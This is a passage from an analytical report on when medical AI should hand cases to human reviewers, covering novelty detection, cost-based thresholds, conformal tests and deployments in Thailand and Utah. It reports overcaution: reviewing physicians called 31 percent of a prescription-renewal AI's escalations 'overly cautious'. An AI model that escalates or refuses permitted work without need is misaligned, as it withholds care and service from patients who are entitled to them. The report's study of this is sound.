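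Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan got better results by training the detector on some unfamiliar scans. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to separate lung cancer scans from others by the features around each supposed tumour. AUROC rose to 96 percent for the clot scans and 93 percent for the COVID-negative scans. It was still about 91 percent for each group when they left that group out of the training. As few as 20 unfamiliar scans gave good results, so a hospital could collect examples of the mistakes it expects.

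The same study shows how a detector could waste reviewers' time. The developers had fine-tuned the tumour software on scans taken with contrast dye on Siemens machines, but it was about as accurate on scans from other machines and on scans without dye. A detector that flagged these differences would have sent the scans to a radiologist for no benefit. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan say existing detectors are often too sensitive to such differences.

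### Whether unfamiliar cases are the ones the model gets wrong

The liver study by Woodland and colleagues tested whether novelty scores could identify the software's failures. An earlier study that they cite gave some reason to expect that they could. In that study, 96 percent of a program's liver outlines were good enough for clinical use, and the two failures were scans that showed a stent and a build-up of fluid, neither of which had appeared in training.

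Woodland and colleagues counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, was below 95 percent (80 percent for one model). Nearest-neighbour distance separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 94, 87 and 98 percent for three MRI models, but only 65 percent for a CT model. The CT model's own confidence did slightly better, at 72 percent.

There are reasons to be cautious about the MRI results. The 98 percent figure is based on only three successful outlines, because the other 349 scans counted as failures. The researchers also report only the best-performing settings for each method, which probably overstates how well they all work. When failures are rare, even a method with a respectable AUROC can raise many false alarms. The model with the lower cut-off failed on 7 of 352 scans. A hospital using Mahalanobis distance to catch all seven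 would also have flagged about 117 of the 345 good outlines.

Six scans from one patient, who had a large tumour and was missing part of the liver, received unusually high distances. The anatomy was unfamiliar, but the quality of the software's outlines varied widely, and some were acceptable.

Much of the recent evidence on patient records comes from the Netherlands. Azizmalayeri and colleagues studied 10,693 patients at five hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They trained a model on data from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each hospital. They used an autoencoder to sort the patients at the test hospital by how closely they resembled the training patients. At all five hospitals, the prediction error was markedly higher in the dissimilar group. At one hospital, the error rose gradually as similarity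 fell, then jumped for the least similar tenth of patients.

Some of this increase may not come from worse predictions. The study's main measure of error is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived. If every patient in a group has a 3 percent risk and the model correctly predicts 3 percent, the expected score is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. If the risk is 10 percent and the model correctly predicts that, the expected score is 0.09. Patients who look unusual may also be sicker, and a sicker group can have a higher Brier score even if the model predicts their risk just as well.

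Dam and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC instead and found a weaker link between accuracy and the novelty score. They had records of 44,837 patients from three hospitals that use Pacmed Critical, a program that predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within a week of leaving it. Models trained at the other two hospitals were less accurate on Amsterdam UMC's patients than the local model. But their accuracy stayed fairly stable as the novelty score rose, and fell only for the 1 percent of patients with the highest scores.

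The local model's accuracy declined as the scores rose, which is odd because the scores measured how much a patient differed from those at the other two hospitals, and the local model had trained on Amsterdam's own patients. Perhaps patients with higher scores also tended to be harder for any model to predict. When the researchers excluded heart surgery patients, all the models performed about equally well, so the decline may also reflect the mix of patients at each score.

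There were also errors for heart surgery patients that novelty scores are badly suited to finding. OLVG, one of the other hospitals, performs many heart operations, so its model was trained on plenty of these patients. Yet it predicted an average risk of 8.5 percent for those at Amsterdam UMC, when only 2.2 percent died or returned. Dam and colleagues suggest that differences in surgical technique and discharge procedures may explain the gap. As with concept drift, a patient's record can resemble the training data even when the risk is different.

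Similarly, in the heart-valve study, the model still performed worse at one hospital than in its original tests, even after the researchers reweighted the patients there to match the training data. Sending the unfamiliar patients to a doctor would not have fixed this problem.

The heart-valve study is also a chapter of Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026). The thesis reports worse predictions for out-of-distribution patients in two other settings, comparisons of intensive care units and forecasts of which patients will fall. In the unit comparisons, these errors could make a unit with unusual patients look better or worse than it is. The thesis also includes the benchmark from *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), which tested detectors on tables of medical data. The detectors caught obvious cases but performed poorly on subtle shifts.

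The evidence supports flagging extreme scores more than it supports ranking all patients by novelty. The drug impurity data also support this, because among chemicals that looked safe, unfamiliar ones were mutagens only somewhat more often than familiar ones. A hospital should therefore check whether errors rise with the novelty score among its own past patients before it asks doctors to review flagged cases.

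*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (2021) describes a useful test in which developers leave a known group out of the training data and see whether the detector flags its members. For example, a developer could withhold everyone over 60, then compare the model's errors on that group with its errors on everyone else to see whether the flags are worth acting on.

### General-purpose language models

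Most of these tests need a defined set of training data, and a hospital that uses a general-purpose language model rarely has one. The companies that build these models usually don't disclose their training data, which may include much of the public internet.

Full disclosure of the training data might not help much. The data probably covers 70-year-olds and most rare diseases, but it may include no example of choosing a dose for a 70-year-old with two of them. A note about such a patient can consist entirely of familiar words, so its resemblance to the training text is weak evidence that the answer will be right.

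One substitute is a validated scope of use, which lists the tasks, patient groups, languages and types of document on which the hospital has tested the model. The hospital treats everything else as out of scope. If it has tested the model only on summarising English notes about adults, it sends notes about children and questions about doses to a person. The hospital has its own test cases, so it can also measure how far a new case is from them to find unusual combinations. The scope shows only where someone has checked the model's answers, and the hospital has to repeat the tests when the company changes the model.

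Another substitute is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it writes, and measure how much the answers disagree. A program groups the answers by meaning, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same, and computes the entropy

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group. If ten attempts give pneumonia six times, heart failure three times and a blood clot once, the entropy is about 1.3. If all ten agree, it is zero.

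Repeating the question works with any model a hospital can query, but it takes several times as much computing. High entropy in the answers doesn't distinguish an unfamiliar case from an ambiguous one. Low entropy can be more dangerous, because a model that has learned something false may repeat it ten times.

The findings on abstention that *OmniMed-Jev* cites give little reason to let the model decide by itself when to hand over a case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* tested models on cases with missing evidence, but a patient's record can be complete and still describe someone unlike any patient the hospital has tested the model on. For now, the validated scope is a safer basis for an escalation rule. Disagreement among repeated answers is an additional reason to flag a case within that scope.

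## Where to set the threshold

The best threshold for sending a case to a person depends on how much a review costs, how serious an error would be, and how much better the reviewer is than the model.

### A rule based on costs

The rule that Kompa and colleagues describe, in which a model gets a small penalty for abstaining and a larger one for a wrong answer, goes back at least to 1970, when C. K. Chow worked out the best trade-off between errors and abstentions in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. If the penalty for abstaining on a yes-or-no question is a fifth of the penalty for a wrong answer, the model answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise abstains. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the model doesn't need exact probabilities,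 since 0.88 and 0.96 are both above the cut-off and lead to the same answer.

Chow's rule charges the same amount for every refusal, as if whoever takes over always did equally well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replace this fixed charge with the expert's own chance of error and allow for an added cost of asking. Let m be the model's chance of error on a case, h the human expert's, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Accepting the model's answer has an expected cost of m × E. Sending the case to the expert costs R + h × E. Review is therefore cheaper when

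m − h > R / E

Suppose a review costs 20 and an error costs 2,000. R / E is then 0.01, so a review is worth its cost when the model is more than one percentage point more likely to err than the expert. If the model has a 4 percent chance of being wrong about the 70-year-old and a specialist has a 2 percent chance, the review costs 20 and prevents an expected loss of 40. If both have a 30 percent chance of being wrong, the review still costs 20 but doesn't reduce the expected loss, even if the case looks worrying.

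The expert's error rate is hard to obtain. A hospital can't simply use its doctors' average, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for doctors too. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) models how radiologists would perform on mammograms if software decided the clearest cases. The model matched the data only when it allowed for the correlation between the radiologists' scores and the software's.

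Handing over a case can also change the reviewer's performance. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians missed more after learning that a model had abstained, and *OmniMed-Jev* concludes that deferral moves errors instead of removing them. h should therefore be estimated from reviews of flagged cases under normal working conditions.

The formula also uses a single cost for all errors, but errors in medicine rarely cost the same. Suppose a missed cancer costs 2,000 and a needless biopsy costs 200. If each answer has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, the expected cost of error is 60 for "no cancer" and 6 for "cancer". If a review costs 20 and the expert is nearly always right, only the "no cancer" answer is worth checking.

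### From a novelty score to a chance of error

The cost rule requires a probability of error, which a novelty score doesn't provide. To estimate that probability from the score, a hospital can sort past cases with known outcomes into bands by novelty score and count the errors that the model and unaided doctors made in each band.

Suppose it does this for 10,000 cases. Among the 9,400 with the lowest scores, the model and the doctors are each wrong 3 percent of the time. In the next 400, the model is wrong 4 percent of the time and the doctors 3.5 percent. In the top 200, the model is wrong 9 percent of the time and the doctors 4 percent. Given the costs above, review is worthwhile only where the model's error rate is more than one point higher than the doctors'. That is true only in the top band, so the threshold belongs at its lower edge. But the 9 percent figure is based on only 18 errors,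 so the model's true error rate in that band could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 14 percent.

A threshold on the novelty score is useful only if errors rise with the score. Dam and colleagues' intensive care results would justify flagging only about the 1 percent of patients with the highest scores.

Chow's rule withholds a prediction when the model's estimated probability of being right falls below a single threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this rule stops giving the best trade-off between wrong answers and withheld ones when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different answers. The errors can be large. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models that read brain MRI scans, in which average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 82 and 97 percent.

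A hospital could also use confidence and novelty together. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. It refers a case when

(1 − a − b) × (1 − confidence) + b × (density ratio) > a

Here a is the penalty for sending a familiar case to review, and b is the penalty for answering an unfamiliar one. The density ratio is the case's probability among unfamiliar cases divided by its probability among familiar ones. If a and b are both 0.1, a case with a density ratio near zero goes to review when confidence is below 87.5 percent. A case with 99 percent confidence goes to review when its density ratio is above 0.92.

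This rule always sends a record to review if it could never occur in the training distribution. That would include the 70-year-old, about whom the treatment model was 92 percent confident. Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that a cut-off on confidence alone can give arbitrarily bad decisions when a category, such as a disease, is missing from the training data. The density ratio is hard to estimate in practice because developers rarely have a representative sample of the cases their training data missed.

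### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose a hospital's software makes 10,000 predictions, and 200 of them (2 percent) are for unfamiliar patients. A detector that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,800 will flag 180 unfamiliar patients and 490 familiar ones. Only 27 percent of its 670 flags are correct.

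Researchers often choose clinical cut-offs from a curve that plots true positive rates, like the 90 percent here, against false positive rates, like the 5 percent. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) objects that these rates are not relevant to the choice of treatment. They give the chance of a flag when it is already known whether the patient is unfamiliar. A doctor with a flagged patient needs to know the chance that the patient is unfamiliar, which is 27 percent.

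A stricter threshold requires a higher novelty score before the software raises a flag. The table assumes that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar patients follow bell curves of equal width.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar cases caught | False alarm rate | Flags | Correct flags | Unfamiliar cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 73% | 1% | 244 | 146 (60%) | 54 |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 670 | 180 (27%) | 20 |
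| Looser | 95% | 10% | 1,170 | 190 (16%) | 10 |

The hospital should choose between the rows by looking at what each step adds. Moving from the original threshold to the looser one adds 500 reviews and finds 10 more unfamiliar patients. At 20 per review, each additional patient found costs 1,000. Since an error costs 2,000, the move is worthwhile only if the model is at least 50 percentage points more likely than the expert to be wrong about those patients, assuming that reviewing familiar patients brings no benefit. Moving from the stricter threshold to the original one costs about 250 per additional patient found, so a gap of 12.5 points is enough.

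The share of correct flags also depends on how common unfamiliar patients are where the hospital uses the software. If 0.2 percent of patients were unfamiliar, the original threshold would give 517 flags, and 18 of them, or 3 percent, would be correct. At a specialist clinic where 20 percent were unfamiliar, 82 percent of the flags would be correct. A manufacturer therefore can't promise every customer the same share of correct flags.

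### Four ways to fix the cut-off

The simplest method is to set the threshold at a percentile of the training scores, such as the score that 95 percent of training cases fall below. This doesn't require outcome data or an estimate of how much harm or extra work errors cause. But developers have usually fitted the detector to those same cases, which can make their scores lower than those of new patients who are just as typical. The detector would then flag more than 5 percent of typical patients. Developers can avoid this by taking the percentile from cases they kept out of training. The 95 percent figure is still only a convention, and at that setting Mahalanobis distance missed almost half of the blood-clot scans in Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's test.

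A conformal test adds a guarantee about false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, explain how it works. The developer sets aside n familiar cases, called the calibration set, and computes their novelty scores. For a new patient, the software computes

p = (1 + number of calibration cases with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 999 calibration cases and 19 of them score at least as high as the new patient. Then p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. If the system flags every patient with p at or below 0.05, the chance of flagging a familiar patient is at most 5 percent. This holds for any detector and any shape of data, as long as new familiar patients come from the same distribution as the calibration cases and the calibration set contains no unfamiliar ones.

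The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that a user with an "unlucky" set can permanently have too many false alarms. With 99 calibration cases and a 5 percent target, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent, while with 999 cases it will usually be between 4 and 6 percent. The researchers offer a stricter version that keeps false alarms within the limit for, say, 90 percent of users, although it may detect fewer unfamiliar cases.

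A conformal test does not guarantee that the detector will catch unfamiliar patients. A program that gave every patient a random novelty score would still meet the 5 percent limit, but it would catch only 5 percent of unfamiliar patients. Because the limit applies to the share of familiar patients who are flagged, the share of flags that are wrong can be much higher, as in the example above, where it was 73 percent. Bates and colleagues show that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical correction, can limit the share of wrong flags on average when a hospital tests many cases as a batch. The procedure requires stronger evidence for each flag, so more unfamiliar patients may go unnoticed.

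A hospital can instead start from its reviewers' capacity. If its doctors can review 300 of every 10,000 cases, the software flags the 300 with the highest scores. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends such a cap when nobody can assign a cost to abstaining and the main limit is how fast people can process cases. The cap is easy to explain to staff and keeps the queue manageable. But it doesn't show whether the 301st case was safe to leave to the model, and if two reviewers resign, the threshold rises even though the cases haven't changed. If capacity is far below what the cost rule requires, the hospital should hire more reviewers or use the model for fewer patients.

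Measured harm is the best basis for a cut-off, because it is the only one of the four that uses the model's actual mistakes. Amberg and colleagues used data on drug impurities to judge a probability cut-off of 0.2 by the mutagens it would miss. A hospital that can't estimate the cost of a review can set a limit on the error rate instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a rule that leaves as many cases as possible to the model while keeping the error rate among those cases below that limit.

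Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, turn such a target into a test that a diagnostic model must pass before a hospital uses it. The model collects a patient's history and test results, then rates whether this evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, without seeing its own reasoning or proposed diagnosis. The hospital provisionally accepts the half of its calibration cases with the highest ratings. It estimates a range for the accuracy of those diagnoses, allowing for chance, and the lower end must be at least 95 percent. If the model fails, the hospital tries selecting cases by how well five separate runs of the model agree instead. If that fails too, doctors review every case.

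The allowance for chance makes it hard for a model to pass on a small sample. If 49 of 50 accepted diagnoses are correct, the accuracy is 98 percent, but the lower limit is only about 91.5 percent. With 294 correct out of 300, the accuracy is the same, but the lower limit is 96 percent and the model passes.

The procedure accepted about half of 551 acute-care cases, and 98.9 percent of those predictions were correct. For abdominal pain, the figure was 96.7 percent, close enough to the target that a sample could miss it by chance. Using agreement across five runs raised it to 99 percent. For a broad mix of specialties, where the model was right only 48 percent of the time, the procedure sent every case to a doctor. However, a complete record of someone unlike the calibration patients could get a high rating.

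### Systems that learn when to hand over a case

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a Google system that learns from past outcomes which cases to give to clinicians. The paper is a preprint of a 2023 *Nature Medicine* article. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It estimates at which scores clinicians do better than the model, then gives them new cases with those scores. This resembles the cost rule with a review cost of zero, except that developers choose how to weigh missed disease against false positives.

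The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. When CoDoC passed cases to the usual two readers, it matched their cancer detection rate, while recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Google DeepMind (2023) reports a 25 percent reduction in false positives, but the reduction appears to be about a fifth in the preprint's table, where the rate fell from 3.9 to 3.1 percent of women without cancer.

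For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial programs but not the two most accurate. To find out why, the researchers let CoDoC learn from the test cases themselves, which would normally invalidate the results. The two programs still barely improved, so no rule based on their confidence could have helped much.

CoDoC relies on the model's confidence, not on how novel a case is. It adapted to a US screening centre whose patients were not in the diagnostic model's training data, and it needed as few as 40 local cases to outperform both the model and the clinicians. It also passed more of the women over 70 in Britain to clinicians, a group for which the model produced more false positives than clinicians did. But if an unfamiliar tumour gets the same low score as healthy tissue, CoDoC cannot tell them apart.

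Later systems also rely on confidence. Verboom and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that let the software decide only when it was confident, using 41,469 Dutch mammograms (AuntMinnie, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). Radiologists still had to read 61.9 percent of the examinations (*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*). The approach detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, both similar to standard double reading (Healthcare in Europe). For liver scarring on CT scans, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a similar system cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74 to 92 percent.

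Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, had less success with a learned rule that chose between the model and a radiologist. On 324 chest X-rays, the rule was 92.0 percent accurate, the same as the model alone. Accuracy rose to 97.5 percent when the rule could also send a case to a radiologist together with the model's output. It was just as high when the rule's only input was the name of the condition. A rule with only that input learns whether the model or the radiologist is better at finding fractures, for example, but it treats every patient the same, so it doesn't protect unusual patients.

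Learned rules may also fail on unfamiliar images. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested several deferral methods on retinal photographs, using models trained to detect glaucoma. Small changes in the assumed penalty for deferral greatly changed how many images the learned rules referred, and blurring the images or adding noise made this sensitivity worse. On noisy images, one learned rule consistently referred images that the model had classified correctly. Thresholds on the model's uncertainty generally worked better, but a tiny adjustment sometimes made the software refer every image.

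The SA-ROC method lets clinicians choose how reliable the software must be, then finds the thresholds that achieve it. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the model's risk scores into three zones. In the rule-in zone, at least a chosen share of patients, such as 95 percent, must have the disease. In the rule-out zone, at least a chosen share must be free of it. The software can act alone in both zones, and a person must review every case in the gray zone between them.

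Kim and colleagues applied this to two FDA-cleared programs and 1,000 mammograms. One program had a higher AUROC, 92.8 percent against 88.2. But when the rule-out zone could contain no cancers, that program cleared 167 women and the other cleared 290. A hospital that wants software to clear healthy women safely might buy the wrong product if it compares only AUROC. Radiologists were least accurate in the rule-out zone, where they often suspected cancer in healthy women, so human review can also add errors.

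Meeting a 100 percent target in a sample doesn't guarantee that the rule-out zone contains no cancers, since finding none among 290 women is still consistent with a true rate of about 1 percent. A zone's reliability is also an average over its patients. If 10 of the 1,000 patients in a rule-out zone have cancer, the zone meets a 99 percent target, but all 10 may be among the 100 patients closest to the gray zone, whose risk would then be 10 percent. Under the cost rule, a doctor should probably see those 100.

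Like CoDoC, SA-ROC sorts patients by the model's own score and doesn't measure novelty. The gray zone contains patients with ambiguous scores, so an unfamiliar patient with an extreme score falls in a zone where the software acts alone. A hospital using SA-ROC should run a novelty check first and apply the three zones only to patients who pass.

### Who should choose the number

The threshold should vary with the stakes. According to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), Chow's rule still holds if each case has its own cost of refusal. It also holds if each case has its own cost of error. If a review costs 20 and an error costs 200, review is justified only when the model is at least 10 percentage points more likely to err than the expert. If an error costs 20,000, a gap of 0.1 points is enough. A lender could therefore review a larger share of its mortgage applications than of its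 small-loan applications.

When the stakes are very high, however, nobody can measure the gap in error rates precisely enough. A hospital would need more than 160,000 cases in each group to reliably distinguish an error rate of 1.0 percent from one of 1.1 percent. The practical choice is then to have a person check every case, as the EU AI Act requires for most remote biometric identification.

The developer, the hospital and the regulator each know something the others don't. The developer knows the training data and can explain what a given novelty score means, but has a commercial reason to keep warnings rare. The hospital knows its patients, its reviewers and the consequences of its mistakes, but may be tempted to raise the threshold when short of staff. The regulator can compare many hospitals but can't know the right threshold for each one.

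Kim and colleagues let clinicians set the targets but want experts to agree on benchmark values, because products are hard to compare when every user sets a different standard. This suggests a workable division of responsibility in which the regulator sets the maximum error rate for unreviewed cases, the developer supplies the detector and its calibration data, and the hospital chooses a threshold and shows that it meets the limit. Writing a fixed novelty score into regulation would make little sense, because the same score means something different for every detector. The regulator may also need to check whether the threshold flags some groups much more often than others.

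Hospitals have to recalibrate on local data. One of several possible mistakes is to carry over a threshold from data with a different share of sick patients. The SA-ROC study took its mammograms from a set in which 40 percent of cases were cancers. A rule-in zone that is 95 percent reliable there would be only 22 percent reliable in a population where 1 percent have cancer, even if the software distinguishes sick from healthy equally well in both.

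A threshold is also hard to set when many cases share the same score. When Qiu and colleagues had their model output the probability that its diagnosis was right, more than 60 percent of cases received either 0.95 or 1.0. With a target of 98 percent accuracy, the share of cases the hospital could accept ranged from 40 to 60 percent, depending only on how a program ordered cases with tied scores.

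It is dangerous to recalibrate a novelty detector until local patients look normal. Suppose 30 percent of a hospital's patients are over 60 and the training data included no one over that age. A detector calibrated on patients like those in the training data might flag nearly all of the older patients. If the hospital finds this unworkable and resets the threshold to flag 5 percent of its own patients, at least 25 of every 30 older patients will pass without a warning, even though the model itself has not changed. Before loosening the threshold, the hospital should check the model's errors on older patients. If the model does as well for them as the hospital's doctors do, the hospital can safely stop flagging them. Otherwise, it should stop using the model for patients over 60 until the developer has retrained it.

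## Who reviews a flagged case, and what happens meanwhile

When software flags a patient, the hospital can withhold the model's prediction, show it with a warning, ask for an independent second reading, order another test, or treat the patient as it would without AI. The best choice depends mostly on what caused the flag and how long the decision can wait.

| Action | When it works best | Main weakness |
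|---|---|---|
| Withhold the prediction | The doctor has enough information to decide without it | The doctor may take the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong |
| Show it with a warning | The doctor must act now, and past cases show that the model is still useful | The doctor may trust the prediction too much anyway |
| Independent second reading | The decision can wait for hours or days | The second reader may know no more about such cases than the first |
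| Another test | A missing or doubtful result caused the flag | It doesn't make up for patients missing from the training data |
| Care without AI | A good standard treatment exists | Staff who usually rely on the software may be out of practice |

The patient whose haemoglobin and haematocrit were inconsistent needs a repeat blood test, which is quick. A repeat test won't help the 70-year-old, whose record is accurate. If the 70-year-old has a chronic illness, the decision can probably wait a week for a specialist. In an emergency, the doctor on duty has to act at once, and the safest course is usually the treatment the hospital used before it bought the software.

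A warning doesn't delay anyone in an emergency, and giving the result less weight is one of the options Coleman offers physicians. But the doctor then has a few minutes to decide how much less weight to give it, usually without any figures to go on.

The rule also needs a deadline for review and a default for cases that miss it. Drug companies can treat an unresolved impurity as mutagenic, but in medicine the default depends on what the software does. If it clears healthy people from a screening queue, a flagged person can stay in the queue until a radiologist reads the scan. If it renews heart medication, an unanswered request could interrupt treatment, so a few days' supply may be safer than a full renewal or none.

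### Unreadable photographs in Thai clinics

An early Google project in Thailand shows how a cautious default can cause problems. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used Google's software to look for diabetic eye disease. Before the clinics had the software, nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software gave a result within minutes.

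However, the system did not grade photographs that fell below its quality standard, and under the study's rules those patients were sent to an ophthalmologist at a hospital. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21 percent. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* attributes the ungradable images to poor lighting, and says bad internet connections delayed screening and sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments.

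Refusing to grade a blurred photograph is sensible, because the blur could hide disease. But the nurses could read some of the rejected images themselves and thought many of the hospital trips were unnecessary. Their skill at reading such photographs varied, so their judgement could not fully replace a specialist's. Still, nobody had planned a step between the software's refusal and a hospital trip that could make the patient miss a day's work. At some clinics, nurses discouraged patients from joining the study, and one nurse estimated that 40 to 50 percent of patients declined because they expected to have to go to the hospital.

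Google then changed the procedure. According to its *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, an eye specialist would review each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records before anyone decided on a referral. The specialist could do this without the patient having to travel. An even easier first step is to retake the photograph in a darker room.

A later trial of the software, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022, also treated an ungradable image as a reason for referral. At nine Thai primary care sites, 31.5 percent of 7,651 patients needed a referral because of eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. The software found 91 percent of the patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 85 percent for the retina specialists who read the same images. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists possible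 advantages of the software that the trial left in question, including a more objective judgement of which images are ungradable. A consistent quality standard could help, but the Thai clinics already had one in 2020, and the problem was what happened to patients whose images failed it.

### Utah's rule for repeat prescriptions

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions in Utah, where the state has temporarily waived some of its licensing rules. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

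The AI must send a case to a physician when the clinical complexity exceeds a set threshold, when information conflicts, when the patient may have a complication from the drug, or when a national pharmacy database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

"Clinical complexity" is the vaguest of these triggers. A second Utah pilot, with Legion, uses more specific ones. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must immediately hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect, or who asks for a human. Specific triggers are easier to test, because a tester can pose as a pregnant patient and check whether the AI hands over the case.

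None of these triggers measures novelty. A patient with a rare disease who gives ordinary answers to every question might not set off any of them. The fixed list of drugs gives some protection, like the validated scope of use that a hospital can set for a language model. The AI's information about the patient also matters, because the AI can't notice an unusual medical history that nobody mentions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether the AI should require the patient's existing health record, and compares the risks in emergency, urgent and chronic care. The state has since tightened its requirements on records and continuity of care.

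Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that patients whose renewal the AI refuses can get a code for a free video consultation with a doctor. This is better than what the Thai patients had at first, because it requires no travel. But if the AI can't confirm a patient's identity or read the prescription label, the agreement provides only an email address for technical support, which isn't enough for someone who is running out of a blood thinner.

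The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, then every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone, and finally 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in the first phase about seven months after it began. It also reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. Physicians agreed with 69 percent of the AI's escalations for clinical reasons and called the other 31 percent "overly cautious".

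The 9 percent of recommendations that the first physician did not approve are more worrying than the excess caution. Of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed 72 without escalating them, and the first physician wanted more information about six or seven of those. In the third phase, nobody would look at most such cases. A second physician usually thought the extra information unnecessary, and at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. But according to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the approval rate.

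The physicians' independence is also in doubt. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that patients whose requests need more attention go to doctors who work for Doctronic's own telehealth service. The published figures also come from Doctronic physicians. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious cases. This may be reasonable, but it means that the company's own doctors supply the evidence for loosening its threshold. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, officials called the overcaution good and said that an outside evaluation had begun.

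In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal. Officials also said that reviewers analyse disagreements and score them for risk. After about three months, all the reported disagreements were rated from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

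The American College of Physicians (2026) objects that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't prove the AI is safe. It is concerned about automation bias and errors on atypical patient data. This is a fair criticism of the state's finding that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. If reviewers see the AI's recommendation before they decide, they may agree with it, and with each other, partly because they are following it.

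### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer's knowledge should match the reason for the flag. A specialist in the care of older people can help with the 70-year-old but may not be able to help when a laboratory has changed how it reports a heart enzyme. The software should therefore choose a reviewer based on why the case was flagged, instead of sending it to whichever doctor is free.

Reviewers also need to know how the model can fail. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies and regulators expect people to intervene in AI decisions without knowing what range of decisions the system can make or how it can malfunction. For a doctor, a page listing the kinds of patients missing from the training data, the model's known mistakes and the inputs it ignores would be more useful than a course on machine learning.

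Tschider warns that a human reviewer can serve as a "liability shield", someone who takes the blame for a product that was already unsafe. This is most likely when reviewers are formally responsible but lack the time or information to disagree with the model. A hospital should let reviewers overrule the model without asking permission, and should not judge them by how often they agree with it.

A panel is worth convening when a mistake would be serious and the members know different things. Suppose three specialists are each wrong about 20 percent of the time on a certain kind of case. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 percent. But if all three learned from the same textbooks and none has seen such a case, they may well make the same mistakes, in which case the panel will be wrong nearly 20 percent of the time. It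 therefore helps when toxicologists reviewing an impurity bring in a chemist or an expert on drug metabolism.

### When the case is rare for the expert too

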